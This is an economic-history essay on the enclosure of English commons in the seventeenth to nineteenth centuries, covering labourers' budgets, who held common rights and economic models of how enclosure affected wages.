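The budget below is for a labourer's family in a low-wage county in the late eighteenth century. The husband earns 7s a week and is never out of work. *Expenditure on necessities as a proportion of men's earnings* (2018) puts spending on food and housing at 114 per cent of a man's earnings in low-wage farming areas between 1787 and 1796. The family gleans three and a half bushels of wheat, valued at 5s 6d a bushel.

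| | No use of commons | Fuel and gleaning | Fuel, gleaning and a cow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man's wages | £18 4s | £18 4s | £18 4s | Single report of the weekly wage |
| Gleaned wheat | none | 19s | 19s | Single report of the quantity; average price |
| Cow, after her keep | none | none | £2 10s | Average of nine estimates |
| Food and rent | −£20 15s | −£20 15s | −£20 15s | Average for low-wage farming families |
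| Fuel | −£2 8s | −10s | −10s | Bought: average of five families. Cut: one writer's estimate |
| **Balance** | **−£4 19s** | **−£2 2s** | **+8s** | |

Fuel and gleaning together were worth £2 17s, about a sixth of the man's wages. With a cow the total was £5 7s, or nearly 30 per cent of his wages. If the cow calved every year, as the older estimates assumed, the family in the third column would have £3 9s left over.

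The budget leaves out spending on clothes, soap and candles, and income from extra harvest pay and the wages of the wife and children. The figures come from different places and years. Some of the families included in the food average may also have had a cow or gleaned wheat, and so already bought less food. The differences between the columns are therefore more reliable than the balances. In high-wage farming areas, food and housing took 98 per cent of a man's earnings, so a family there could lose the commons and still come closer to breaking even.

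### Why women and children did the work

The husband spent most of his days working for a farmer. His wife could seldom do the same while she had a baby, because infants rarely survived without breastfeeding. But she could milk a cow or gather fuel near the house and fit the work around her children. The children helped, and they could do useful work on the common before they were old enough for a farmer to hire.

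Historians who measure a family's income by the husband's wage miss what the family got from the commons. A man might earn the same wage the year after an enclosure as the year before, even though his family had lost its milk and fuel. *Beyond the male breadwinner* (2022) criticises earlier research on living standards for measuring income this way.

Humphries cites average earnings of £5 4s a year for women in four south-eastern counties between 1801 and 1805. A wife who did most of the work behind the £5 7s in the budget therefore contributed about as much as she might have earned in wages. The comparison is rough, partly because employers often paid women by the task, in kind or as part of a team (*Wages of women in England, 1260–1850*).

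When a family lost access to the commons, the wife had to find paid work or the household had to live on her husband's earnings. Paid work for women was often seasonal. Among a group of Lincolnshire families in 1868, women's harvest earnings made up about 7 per cent of the year's income, and spring work raised their share to between 12 and 14 per cent. Daughters could go into service. Joseph Plymley, who reported on Shropshire for the Board of Agriculture, wanted them to do so and disapproved of "a daughter kept at home to milk a poor half-starved cow".

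Humphries concludes that the loss of common rights changed women's economic position in the family and made whole households more dependent on wages and on whoever earned them. The prices are good evidence for this greater dependence, but weaker evidence on whether a wife who brought in butter and fuel had more say at home.

### Yearly income and insurance

A shilling mattered far more to a family when the husband was out of work, and a yearly total doesn't reflect that difference. Hammond and Hammond argued that a labourer with common rights could stay in his village through a spell of distress, but that after enclosure his distress was likely to be permanent.

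The budget gives some idea of how long he could hold out. Food and rent cost about 8s a week. The gleaned wheat and the average profit from a cow came to £3 9s, enough for between eight and nine weeks, or about 16 in a year when the cow calved. That would support the family through a bad month or two if it had not already used up the grain and milk.

The cow was imperfect insurance. She might fail to calve the same year the husband lost his work, and she still needed hay. The family could sell her, and at £10 she would pay for 25 weeks of food and rent, but they would then have to save up for another. She would fetch less if the neighbours were selling their cows too.

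Fuel was more dependable, since a stack of turf would heat the house through the winter whatever happened to wages.

Gleaning was worth most in years when bread was expensive. One eighteenth-century writer observed that the amount people gleaned did not vary with the harvest, which made gleaning "most advantageous when most wanted". Three and a half bushels were worth 19s at the prices of the early 1780s and £2 7s at 13s 6d a bushel. But the grain was also worth more to farmers in those years, and Hammond and Hammond found that farmers became less willing to let gleaners have it as corn prices rose.

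## Which villagers had common rights to lose?

How much enclosure harmed labouring families depends on how many kept a cow on the common, how many had only fuel and gleanings, and how many had none of these.

J. M. Neeson and Leigh Shaw-Taylor, the two historians who have done most to count commoners, seem to contradict each other largely because they counted different groups. Neeson, who mainly counted people with some land or a cottage, found a large population of commoners in Northamptonshire, many of whom lost their land when their villages enclosed. Shaw-Taylor counted labourers and found that most of them in the south and east Midlands had no common rights to begin with.

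### Small landholders in Northamptonshire

Historians often treat Northamptonshire as the classic enclosure county (McDonagh and Daniels, *Enclosure stories*, 2012). Acts of Parliament enclosed land in about two-thirds of its parishes after 1730. According to Neeson's *Commoners* (1993), over half of households had common rights in some parishes.

Burton Latimer had 22 owner-occupiers (people who farmed their own land) when it enclosed in 1803. Five years later, according to burtonlatimer.info, seven of them neither owned nor rented any land and six had less than before. The other nine had kept their acreage or added to it. Nearly half of the small tenants had also stopped renting land.

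These figures don't show how much of the change enclosure caused. Smallholders died, retired and sold up in every village, enclosed or not, and one of Burton Latimer's owner-occupiers was 80. Neeson therefore used land tax records to compare parishes that enclosed with parishes that kept their open fields. These records name the owners and occupiers of land each year.

Neeson's thesis, *Common right and enclosure in eighteenth-century Northamptonshire*, reports that in many enclosing parishes two-thirds of commoners sold some or all of their land or left the holdings they rented. In neighbouring open-field parishes, half as many did so over the same period. On that comparison, about a third of commoners would have sold or left anyway, and enclosure accounts for roughly another third. McDonagh and Daniels cite a later estimate by Neeson that enclosure dispossessed 49 per cent of Northamptonshire's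 landholders. If that figure includes everyone who gave up land, some of them would have done so without enclosure.

The number of small owners fell by less than this, because newcomers bought some of the land. Heldring and colleagues cite earlier research in which the number of small landowners fell by 21 per cent in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure and did not change in parishes that stayed open. An enclosed village with 30 small owners might have had 24 a few years later, many of them newcomers.

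The evidence from other counties is mixed. Neeson (1993), in *Decline and disappearance*, recounts Michael Turner's finding that new small owners replaced the old ones in Buckinghamshire. J. M. Martin found the same turnover in Warwickshire, but there the number of small owners also fell, and more children died. Turner's result bears on whether small farms survived, but the families who sold lost their grazing no matter who bought their land.

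The land tax is imperfect evidence. *The Labourer and the Land*, a thesis chapter on enclosure in Worcestershire, summarises the objections of the historian K. D. M. Snell, who thought the tax's categories for small owners arbitrary and its acreages unreliable. Such errors probably occurred in both open and enclosed parishes, so they affect Neeson's comparison less than any single figure. The small sample is a bigger problem, because *Commoners* compares 17 enclosing parishes with only six open ones, and one or two unusual villages among the six could change the result.

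A labourer who neither owned nor rented land would not appear in these records. Neeson's figures are therefore good evidence that many smallholders lost land at enclosure, but they can't show how many labourers lost the use of a common.

### Labourers in the south and east Midlands

Historians had often argued that enclosure made labourers depend on wages by ending their right to keep cows on the common. Shaw-Taylor pointed out that nobody had shown how many labourers had that right. His study of ten settlements, *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001), set out to count them. (A proletariat is a class of people who own no land or business and have to live by wages.)

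Shaw-Taylor listed the owners of land in the common fields and of common-right cottages, then identified their tenants. Finally, he looked up the occupations of both groups, which showed how many of them were labourers.

Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire had 53 common-right cottages in 1798. Each came with the right to graze two cows, a bullock and six sheep. Labourers made up 64 per cent of the village's men but owned only one or two of these cottages (2 or 3 per cent). They made up between 13 and 18 per cent of the tenants, so they rented ten at most. Only one labourer held any land, and his quarter of an acre came with no grazing rights. More than 80 per cent of labouring households had no access to a common-right cottage.

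Farmers rented 69 per cent of the cottages, presumably for the grazing, and some rented as many as five. A labourer may have lived in one of the spare cottages as a subtenant, but he had nowhere to graze a cow unless the farmer let him use the grazing as well. A list of tenants would not show whether any farmers allowed this.

Results were similar in the other villages. Shaw-Taylor concludes that about 85 per cent of farm labourers had no access to common land at the end of the eighteenth century. Craftsmen and traders were more likely than labourers to have a common-right cottage, but most of them did not have one.

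These findings are compatible with Neeson's. In a village of 100 households, 40 of them labourers and 60 of them farmers, smallholders, craftsmen and traders, six of the labourers and 46 of the others might have common rights. Then 52 per cent of households would have them, as Neeson found in some parishes, and 85 per cent of labourers would not, as Shaw-Taylor found. But Weston Turville can't have been such a village, because even if every man there who was not a labourer had common rights, fewer than half of all the men would have had them.

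Much of the case that many labourers kept cows, including part of Humphries's, rests on what people wrote at the time. Shaw-Taylor examined this testimony for the years from about 1760 to 1810 in a separate 2001 article, *Labourers, Cows, Common Rights and Parliamentary Enclosure*. Such remarks are hard to turn into numbers, because a clergyman who regretted that the poor had lost their cows might not say how many had owned one, and "cottager" could mean a labourer or a man with several acres. Labourers who kept cows also did not necessarily graze them on a common. Lord Winchilsea, for example, let enclosed pasture to labourers on his estate for their cows.

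### How much land was open to people without property?

*Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839* (Clark and Clark, 2001) approaches the question through a sample of charity land. This sample is the source of the 27 per cent estimate for 1600, and it also gives a more tentative figure of a third for 1500.

Most of the common land in England in 1600 was stinted, which shut out people without property. The waste that landless people could use was mostly poor land and made up only 4 per cent of England, or about a seventh of all common land. Clark and Clark conclude that private property was already the norm in England by 1600.

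The estimate depends on charity land being typical. People usually left land to a charity so that the rent would support a school or the poor, so they may have been less likely to leave land beside a moor or a fen, where rents were low. If so, the true share of open waste would be higher than the estimate.

Land worth little in rent could also matter to the poor, since a heath that no farmer wanted could supply a family with furze. Even so, if the figure of 4 per cent is even roughly right, most landless families in 1600 did not live beside a large common that they were free to use.

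### Living by wages before 1750

If most labourers had no common rights by the 1790s, their families had either lost them earlier or never had them. Several kinds of evidence suggest that much of the population already lived on wages before Parliament began enclosing on a large scale.

Shaw-Taylor (2011), in *The rise of agrarian capitalism and the decline of family farming*, argues that capitalist farming was dominant in southern and eastern England by 1700. Capitalist farmers were tenants who rented large farms, hired labourers to work them and sold the produce for profit. The north still had more family farms, where the household did most of the work. *Agrarian Capitalism in England c.1700 to c.1850*, a thesis based on records of individual farms, gives some reason for caution because it finds that the usual large-scale measures of capitalist farming do not always match what individual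 households were doing.

Most people also no longer made their living from farming. In 1701, 47 per cent of the labour force in England and Wales worked in agriculture, according to Campop (2024), the website of a group of population historians at Cambridge. The other 53 per cent did not necessarily live by wages alone, because a weaver or a blacksmith might work for himself and keep a cow.

Kumon's *Wealth Inequality in Pre-industrial Rural England* (2021) uses 510 enclosure awards to estimate how many households owned no land or common rights just before enclosure. For parishes with population figures, it compares the number of people who received land with the number of adult men. In most of the counties studied, between 40 and 50 per cent of households were landless. The parishes in the sample were probably more equal than others, since villages with only a few owners had tended to enclose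 earlier.

Kumon's method has errors in both directions. It counts owners who lived elsewhere but received land as villagers, which makes the landless share too low. It also counts cottage tenants who grazed a cow under their landlord's right as landless, which makes the share of people without access to the commons too high.

Kumon cites an estimate that 47 per cent of the rural population already held no land in the late thirteenth century. But a landless family in 1280 may have had far more waste around it than one in 1780, so the similar percentages don't mean that the two depended equally on wages.

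Shaw-Taylor allows that more labourers may have had common rights in earlier centuries but says there is no positive evidence of this. Manor records such as Great Horwood's 1542 limit on cottagers' animals do suggest that poorer villagers kept cows, though these cottagers were not necessarily equivalent to the labourers of 1798.

Some families lost their land and grazing before Parliament was involved. McDonagh and Daniels count 35 places in Northamptonshire that were partly or wholly enclosed before 1600 and another 74 before about 1730. The commission that followed the Midland Rising of 1607 found that landowners had enclosed more than 27,000 acres of the county since 1578 and evicted almost 1,500 people. A study of villages enclosed by Act of Parliament can't include these losses, because the common was already gone.

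Poorer families could also lose access to the common before it was enclosed. If labourers had once rented the cottages that farmers held at Weston Turville, they had already lost their grazing to richer neighbours, and an enclosure award would not record that loss.

### Forests, fens and Burton Latimer's wold

Shaw-Taylor's ten settlements were all in the south and east Midlands, a region of large farms and many labourers. The result may hold for much of lowland England, but it is a poor guide to places with more waste or more family farms. In the Cumbrian parishes Kumon studied, only 13 per cent of households were landless. That figure comes from six awards, however, and the share was 42 per cent in Kumon's five awards from neighbouring Westmorland.

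Neeson found that landless people in royal forests, fenland parishes and other places with large wastes collected firewood, furze and browse (leaves and twigs for animals), among other things. Some of this collecting continued after enclosure if an unenclosed common lay nearby. Clark and Clark's 4 per cent is a national average, and the waste was spread unevenly, so a family on the edge of a forest might have plenty of it while a family in a village of ploughland had none.

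Many villagers in Burton Latimer had common rights to lose, because anyone living in the parish could use its upland wold, even without land or a common-right cottage. Thomas Daniels, who had lived there most of his life, told the commissioners that he had grazed up to three cows on the wold, as had "every House Dweller" who could get a cow. House-dwellers could also cut furze on the wold and, for a few shillings, put a cow on the stubble after the harvest, which cottage owners could do free.

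Seventy-eight people, representing almost half the parish, signed a petition against the enclosure. About two-thirds of them seem to have had no land. Local records give an occupation or status for 23 of these landless petitioners: six labourers, five weavers, four servants, four craftsmen, three householders and a shepherd. Because they owned no land, the House of Commons did not record their opposition.

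The parish officers claimed the cow pasture and furze on behalf of the "poor inhabitants", and even the owner of the tithes supported the claim. Rent from the 73 acres that replaced the wold went towards poor relief; the commissioners did not divide the land among the families. The rector and churchwardens decided who received the money, so a house-dweller who had grazed a cow without asking anybody now had to apply to them for help.

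Burton Latimer is a strong counterexample to any claim that landless people had nothing to lose. A study that counted only land and common-right cottages could miss the house-dwellers, who had neither. But a right to graze a cow was useful only to a family that could afford one, and the petition doesn't show how many of the landless families had cows. It is also unclear how many Midland villages had such an open common, though Shaw-Taylor's results suggest that it was unusual.

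Some evidence suggests that Neeson's findings about small landholders extend beyond Northamptonshire. In data covering 15,000 parishes across England, Heldring and colleagues found that parliamentary enclosure was associated with a significant fall in the share of people who had little or no land. They attribute this to smallholders selling out because they could not afford the costs of enclosure. The result concerns who remained in a parish, so it provides little evidence about whether those people had grazed a common.

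### Uses that left few records

Shaw-Taylor writes that if most of the poor had no common rights, they lost nothing at enclosure. That conclusion is reasonable for grazing but too strong for their other uses of the land. Neeson stressed that labourers without animals still gathered fuel, nuts and berries and gleaned after the harvest. Their children earned money by minding sheep and pigs or scaring crows. None of this required a common-right cottage, so it would not appear in a list of cottages and their tenants.

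E. P. Thompson thought that by the later eighteenth century many labourers could use only the wastes and the *baulks*, the unploughed edges between strips. Farmers tolerated this partly because they wanted workers close by at harvest, and partly because people who fed themselves cost less in poor relief. If Thompson was right, many of these families depended on the goodwill of the same farmers who employed them. The historian Sara Birtles objected that Thompson used "customary rights" too loosely, since people at the time knew very well who had a legal right. But a family could lose its fuel at enclosure even if it had never had a legal right to cut it.

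In Derbyshire in 1789, an old woman told the traveller John Byng that enclosure had taken the cottage she rented for 50s a year, along with her garden, her beehives, her share in a flock of sheep, the feed for her geese and the fuel for her fire. Her new cottage cost £9 10s a year and had no land. Byng was nostalgic for the old countryside and may have embellished her story. Still, enclosure records would mostly omit losses like hers, because the compensation for any grazing right would have gone to her landlord.

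No one has counted how many labouring families gathered fuel or food in this way. The practice probably varied between villages at least as much as grazing did, since a village with nearly all its land ploughed had little furze or turf to cut.

### A farmer's memoir of Warmington

In the early nineteenth century a farmer in Warmington, Warwickshire, wrote an anonymous memoir, a "Short history" of the village that covers its enclosure in 1777. Hindle (2024), in *The view from the yardlands*, identifies the farmer and uses the memoir to reopen the debate over the effects of enclosure. Before 1777 the village's freeholders measured their farms in *yardlands*, a traditional unit of open-field land, often about 30 acres. The memoir records how much enclosed land each owner received in exchange. It also describes the changes in the landscape and in relations between farmers and their workers.

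The author had yardlands of his own and did well out of the award, so he had no grievance about his own compensation. Hindle finds him highly sensitive to what enclosure had done to the rest of the village, which makes him a more persuasive critic than a man who had lost his farm. But he was writing decades later, and we can't tell from one farmer's memories how many of his poorer neighbours had kept a cow.

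### Who lost what

The table shows the usual position in a village enclosed by Act of Parliament. A family could belong to more than one group, since a smallholder might also work for wages or rent a cottage.

| | What they could use before | What they lost | What they received | How many there were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smallholder** | Strips in the open fields, with grazing in proportion | The shared grazing, and often some or all of the land as well | Owners: an enclosed plot and a share of the costs. Tenants: nothing of their own | Many in Northamptonshire. The number of small owners there fell by 21 per cent after enclosure |
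| **Cottage owner** | Grazing attached to the house, often for two cows and some sheep | The grazing, and usually the cow | A plot, often too small to feed a cow | Few among the poor. Labourers owned one or two of Weston Turville's 53 common-right cottages |
| **Cottage tenant** | The landlord's grazing right, for as long as they rented the cottage | The grazing | Nothing. The landlord received the plot | A minority of labourers. They rented at most ten of the 53 cottages |
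| **Landless labourer** | Usually no grazing. Fuel, wild food and gleaning where the neighbours allowed it | Fuel and wild food from the common. In places like Burton Latimer, pasture for a cow too | Usually nothing. Sometimes a share of poor relief paid for by land set aside | About 85 per cent of labourers had no common rights, by Shaw-Taylor's estimate. Nobody has counted how many gathered fuel or food |

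## How does losing a fallback affect wages, and did landowners intend it?

Losing a fallback can lower a labourer's wage by weakening his bargaining position with employers and by increasing the number of people looking for paid work.

### Bargaining with one farmer

Suppose a labourer's work is worth 10 shillings a week to a farmer. If the labourer turns the job down, he can spend the week gathering furze and food worth 4 shillings on the common. Any wage between 4 and 10 shillings leaves both men better off than no deal. Economists call the 6-shilling difference the *surplus*. If the two men split it equally, the labourer's wage is 7 shillings, which is the 4 he could get from the common plus half the surplus.

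Now the landowners enclose the common, and the labourer has nothing to live on without the job. The surplus grows to 10 shillings, and an equal split gives him 5. His work is the same and worth as much as before, but he earns 2 shillings less and the farmer keeps 2 shillings more. With an equal split, his wage falls by sixpence for every shilling he loses from his fallback.

This example assumes he had to give up the 4 shillings to take the job. That is true of furze he would have cut himself, but the family gets milk from a cow whether or not he goes to work, because his wife does the milking. If they lose the cow, they lose the milk whatever happens to his wage, and the wage may fall too, since he can't hold out as long for a better offer.

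The wage can rise if a second farmer also needs a man. If the first offers 5 shillings, the second can offer 6 and still gain 4, and the bidding can go on until the wage is close to 10. The labourer's best alternative is now the other farmer's offer, so losing the common hardly affects his wage. At harvest, when every farmer wanted men at once, the common probably made little difference to pay.

When there were more men than jobs, as there might be in January, labourers undercut each other. While the common was open, none of them would work for less than the 4 shillings he could make there. Once it was closed, they might accept less, down to whatever the parish would give them in poor relief. The number of employers also mattered. At Timworth, where four farmers paid nearly all the tax for the poor, a labourer who fell out with one of them had few others to ask for work.

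### When open land sets the wage

Enclosure can lower wages even when farmers compete for labourers, if it reduces what all labourers could earn elsewhere. The economist Martin Weitzman proved this for a simple case in 1974 by comparing land that anyone may use with the same land under private owners. *The distributive impact of privatization*, from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), restates his proof with a single diagram.

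People keep moving onto open land as long as they can do better there than elsewhere. They share the output, so each takes home the *average product*, which is total output divided by the number of workers. A private owner hires a worker only if that worker adds at least his wage to the output. The amount the last worker adds, the *marginal product*, is lower than the average because each extra worker leaves everyone with less land to work. When open land becomes private, pay therefore falls from the average product to the marginal product, and the owner keeps the difference as rent.

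Cohen and Weitzman (1975) applied this reasoning to English enclosure. In one example, five labourers divide themselves between two villages, and each village's output depends on how many work there.

| Labourers in the village | Output of village A | Output of village B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 16.5 |

While the land is open, three people work in A and two in B. Everyone gets 6 units, so nobody has a reason to move. But the third labourer in A adds only 2 units to output there and would add 4.5 in B.

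Private owners correct this waste. The wage settles at 4 units, so the owner of A won't employ a third man who adds only 2, and the owner of B hires him instead. Total output rises from 30 to 32.5, but the labourers' share falls from 30 to 20, and the owners collect the other 12.5.

The two villages together are now richer, but every labourer is a third poorer. The owners could compensate the labourers for the 10 units they lost and still be 2.5 ahead, but nothing in the market makes them do so. Weitzman concluded that people without property may have good reason to oppose such improvements "unless they get a specific kickback in one form or another".

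Cohen and Weitzman proved that labourers lose from enclosure in every case their model covers. If the wage after enclosure matched what people had earned before, each owner's last few workers would cost him more than they added to the harvest, so he would dismiss them. They would then compete for jobs until the wage fell. Landowners could employ some of them by spending rents on servants, new buildings and manufactured goods, but this can't bring the wage back to its old level, because the money comes out of a harvest that fewer people are now growing.

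### How far output has to rise

Cohen and Weitzman assumed that enclosure moved workers around but did not improve farming. Baker and Conning's *A Model of Enclosures* (2025) allows for better farming and finds that how much it must improve before labourers gain depends on two numbers.

The first, *θ* (theta), is the ratio of enclosed to open land's output, given the same amount of land and labour. If θ is 1.1, enclosure raises output by 10 per cent. The second, *α* (alpha), is labour's share of output when owners pay each worker his marginal product. If α is two-thirds, 1 per cent more labour adds about two-thirds of a per cent to output, and the marginal product is two-thirds of the average product.

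Suppose the open land produces 100 units a year. Nobody charges rent for it, so labour receives all 100. Once owners have enclosed all of it, output is 100 × θ, and labour receives 100 × α × θ. Labourers gain only if that is more than 100:

α × θ > 1, which means θ > 1/α

With α at two-thirds, θ has to exceed 1.5.

| θ | Total output | Labour receives | Landowners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 67 | 33 |
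| 1.1 | 110 | 73 | 37 |
| 1.45 | 145 | 97 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 100 | 50 |

If labour's share of output, α, is two-thirds, enclosure could raise output by 45 per cent and still leave labourers slightly worse off, because landowners now take the other third. The increase needed for labourers to break even varies a good deal with α. Output would have to rise by only 25 per cent if α were four-fifths, but it would have to double if α were half. Baker and Conning chose two-thirds to draw their diagrams, not as an estimate for England.

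Weitzman's result therefore depends on his assumptions. In *Free Access versus Private Property in a Resource*, De Meza and Gould (1987) found several kinds of case in which everyone who lost free access ended up better off, even without compensation. This could happen even if the new owners had no competitors when they sold their produce or hired their workers. In Baker and Conning's model, a large enough rise in productivity has the same effect. When θ is above 1/α, owners compete so strongly for workers that the wage rises above what people used to earn on open land.

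### Labourers who had no share in the common

The table assumes that labourers had shared everything the open land produced. If Shaw-Taylor is right, most farm labourers in the late eighteenth century had no such share.

If the commoners instead fully control who may use the land, labour gets 67 of the 100 units produced as wages, and the people with common rights get 33 as the return on those rights. A labourer without rights lives on his part of the 67. If enclosure raises output by 10 per cent, labour's wages rise to 73 units and his pay rises by 10 per cent. He gains whenever θ is more than 1, so a small improvement in farming is enough for him, while someone who had shared freely in the land needs output to rise by half.

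The commoners lose their 33 units unless someone compensates them. A cottager who kept a cow and also worked for wages could end up with a poorer family even if his wage rose 10 per cent, because the extra pay did not cover the milk they lost.

Many villages fell between these extremes. Baker and Conning model these villages by letting a newcomer to the common keep part of the rent of the land he uses. If he keeps half, and α is two-thirds, the threshold is 1.25. A labourer who cut turf on the common but had no grazing might fall in this range. The dispute over who held common rights therefore matters to the theory as well as the history, because the same rise in output could help labourers in one village and hurt them in another.

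### Why an owner might enclose when output falls

An owner deciding whether to enclose compares his rent with the cost of fencing. He has no reason to count what the people he displaces will lose.

Take 100 equal plots of open land, each worked by ten people and producing 100 bushels of grain a year, so that everyone earns 10 bushels. Suppose enclosure does nothing to improve farming (θ is 1) and α is again two-thirds. One owner encloses his plot. He has to pay each worker about 10 bushels, because people can get that much on the open land. By Baker and Conning's equations, he profits most by keeping only three of the ten. The plot now produces about 44 bushels, of which he pays about 30 in wages and keeps nearly 15.

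The other seven people crowd onto the remaining 99 plots, where they add about 47 bushels between them. The whole area now produces roughly 9 bushels less. The owner is 15 bushels better off, while the people who work the land have lost about 24.

As more owners enclose, more people crowd onto the remaining open land and earn less there. Owners can then pay lower wages, so enclosing becomes more profitable. The rent from a plot rises from about 15 bushels for the first owner to enclose to 33 when every plot is enclosed.

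Now suppose a fence costs 20 bushels a year. No owner would enclose alone, since he would spend 20 to get 15. But if he expects the others to enclose, he should do the same. The land could stay open for generations and then be enclosed quickly, even though each plot would then yield 80 bushels after the cost of its fence instead of 100. Baker and Conning show that such a race can start even when θ is below 1 and enclosure makes the land less productive.

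This happens only while θ is below 1/α. Above that, enclosing a plot increases the number of people it employs, so wages rise and the next owner has less to gain from enclosing.

Full compensation would prevent the wasteful enclosures. The first owner would owe the users of his plot about 33 bushels a year for the land they had lost, more than twice the rent he could collect. Parliament required compensation for legal rights, but a landowner could ignore the losses enclosure would cause everyone else.

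There is some historical evidence of the crowding. Cohen and Weitzman cite the historian W. G. Hoskins, who found that people displaced by enclosure in sixteenth-century Leicestershire drifted to the towns and to large open-field villages that still needed labour.

### Where England did not fit the models

In their model, Cohen and Weitzman assumed that a labourer could join any open village and claim an equal share of what it produced. They defended this as a rough description of the Middle Ages, and said they knew of no evidence that villagers had tried to keep newcomers out. By the sixteenth century, however, manor courts such as Millom's were trying to exclude them. Cohen and Weitzman also acknowledged that villagers held very unequal amounts of land by the fourteenth century. The corn on each strip belonged to one farmer long before enclosure, so a labourer in an open-field village never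 received the average product of the ploughland.

They meant the model mainly for enclosures between the mid-fifteenth and mid-eighteenth centuries. They thought many later acts of Parliament only confirmed what had already happened, because by then much of the land was private in practice. If so, the model has little bearing on the years for which historians have the best records.

Both models also fix the number of workers. In England, women and children did much of the work on the common, and many of them had to look for paid work when it closed. This would push pay down further than the models imply. Baker and Conning extend their model to include manufacturing, which competes with farms for labour. A labourer displaced near a growing mill town could look for work there, so wages nearby would probably fall less.

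These models also assume that workers can move freely to wherever the pay is best, but real families could not move so easily. Where moving was hard and a few farmers did all the hiring, wages could fall below the marginal product of labor, and workers' weaker bargaining position would then add to the loss from crowding.

Real wages in England fell steeply between about 1500 and 1700. Cohen and Weitzman suggested that enclosure was partly responsible, while most economic historians of their day blamed population growth. Either cause would lower wages, raise rents and fill the remaining open villages with poor people, so the long-run wage record doesn't settle how well the theory fits. Cohen and Weitzman admitted that theory alone could not rule out either explanation.

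There is more direct evidence from Mexico that people stay on land to keep their claim to it. Farmers on *ejidos* (land held by a community) once had to keep using their plots or risk losing them. In the 1990s the government began giving them certificates of ownership. Baker and Conning report that households with a certificate became 28 per cent more likely to have a member who had migrated. This supports one part of the theory, that insecure rights keep too many people on the land. But these families could leave and still own their plots, whereas an English labourer who lost the use of a common usually left with nothing. The finding also concerns migration, not wages.

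### What supporters of enclosure said about labourers

Some supporters of enclosure openly wanted labourers to have less to fall back on. John Bishton, who reported on Shropshire for the Board of Agriculture in 1794, complained that using common land "operates upon the mind as a sort of independence". He expected that after enclosure labourers would work every day of the year and put their children out to work early, and that the lower ranks would be more obedient.

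Carson (2006), in *Written in Footnotes of Fire and Blood*, reprints this passage and others like it. One writer warned that if a labourer had more land than his family could cultivate in the evenings, the farmer could no longer depend on him for constant work. Another thought that independent labourers would be among the greatest evils that could befall agriculture.

These men wrote more about steady work than about low wages, but steady work can also lower wages. If 50 labourers each work six days a week instead of four, farmers have 300 days of labour to hire instead of 200, so they can offer less for each day. An eighteenth-century essayist wanted workers in manufacturing to do six days' work for what they then earned in four, which would have cut their daily pay by a third.

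Similar complaints date from well before and well after the main period of parliamentary enclosure. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes a work printed in 1714 in which the antiquary John Aubrey complained that poor people cared for nobody, "having no dependence on any body". Aubrey blamed the break-up of manors rather than the commons. In 1834 the Poor Law Commissioners reported that farmers objected to labourers having gardens because "the more they work for themselves, the less they work for us". Ten years later a witness from Newbury in Berkshire told a parliamentary committee on enclosure that the poor would not look for work until they had to. He was pleased that a recent enclosure had made the poor of one parish look to wealthier people for employment.

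Such remarks show that some people wanted this result, but not how many. Carson, who is hostile to enclosure, admits having no figures on how typical they were. About half of the passages in the main list are about the poor in general and don't mention land or farming. Bishton was also arguing for enclosure, so he had a reason to list every advantage he could think of. Still, he evidently expected landowners to want a more obedient workforce.

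Other landowners and writers disagreed with him. Lord Winchilsea and Robert Barclay, for example, saw advantages in letting labourers keep cows. Arthur Young wrote in 1771 that the lower classes must be kept poor "or they will never be industrious". Yet Hammond and Hammond list Young, David Davies, Sir Frederic Eden and Sir John Sinclair, the Board's first president, among those who did not accept that labourers should live in misery for the sake of better farming.

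### Marx and Wakefield

At the end of the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx asked how society had become divided between people who owned land and capital and people who had only their labour to sell. He answered that landowners had driven the peasants off the land by force. This gave the landowners a larger surplus from the land, some of which became capital, and left the peasants with no choice but to work for wages. Marx called this "so-called primitive accumulation", meaning the first gathering of capital, before capitalism could grow from its own profits. He thought it had begun in the late fifteenth century, so parliamentary enclosure came near its end. He also thought it had led to a more efficient way of producing things, but had done terrible harm to the people it uprooted.

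Cohen and Weitzman designed their model partly to show that Marx's account made economic sense. In the model, a landlord only wants to maximise the income from his land. He dismisses the workers he doesn't need, and they have to look for wages elsewhere. If many landlords do this, they create a large class of wage labourers without intending to. Marx could therefore be right about the effects of enclosure even if men like Bishton were unusual.

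Edward Gibbon Wakefield, an English promoter of colonial settlement, did intend to keep workers dependent on wages. He observed in the first half of the nineteenth century that land in the colonies was so plentiful that labourers could soon get farms of their own. Wages were therefore high, and employers struggled to keep their workers, a problem Wakefield called "inconstancy of labour". He proposed that governments take control of the unsettled land and sell it only at a "sufficient price", high enough to keep new arrivals working for wages for longer. Marx devoted the last chapter of the first volume of *Capital* to Wakefield's theory. He thought that Wakefield, a supporter of capitalism, had unintentionally revealed that it required workers who had no land to live on.

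In South Australia and New Zealand, settlers displaced the native peoples, but pressure from squatters kept the authorities from charging the price Wakefield wanted. Governments in parts of sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America went further than he proposed and severely restricted small farmers' access to land to create a supply of wage labour.

Wakefield's plan depended on one authority controlling all the land. In the example of the 100 plots, if fences cost 20 bushels a year, the owner of one plot would not enclose it alone. A company that owned all 100 would enclose them together and make about 13 bushels a year from each, because it could count on wages falling as the open land disappeared. But if θ were above 1/α, enclosure would raise wages, and the company would leave some land open to keep labour cheap.

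Most English landowners were in the position of the man with one plot, whose enclosure lowered everyone's earnings in the area by less than a quarter of one per cent. He paid for the fence himself but shared the benefit of slightly cheaper labour with every other employer, so cheap labour alone would have been a poor reason to enclose. Landowners acting together had more reason to seek it, and they could act together in Parliament, where they were well represented. But each enclosure act still began with the landowners of one village, who had to expect a return on their own money.

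### Higher rents

Landowners earned their return from enclosure through higher rents. The economic historian Robert Allen, whom Baker and Conning quote, wrote in 1982 that the immediate cause of enclosure had never been in doubt. Landowners started it because they expected their tenants to pay more for enclosed land. In later work on the south Midlands, Allen argued that farmers had already made large improvements under the open-field system, and that landowners enclosed to get a bigger share of the proceeds.

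Cohen and Weitzman thought that seeking the highest possible rent was a new habit. A medieval lord valued his land partly for the men who lived on it, since they owed him services and could fight for him. Even in the eighteenth century, some old landed families didn't raise their rents when corn prices were high, because doing so would have damaged their reputation.

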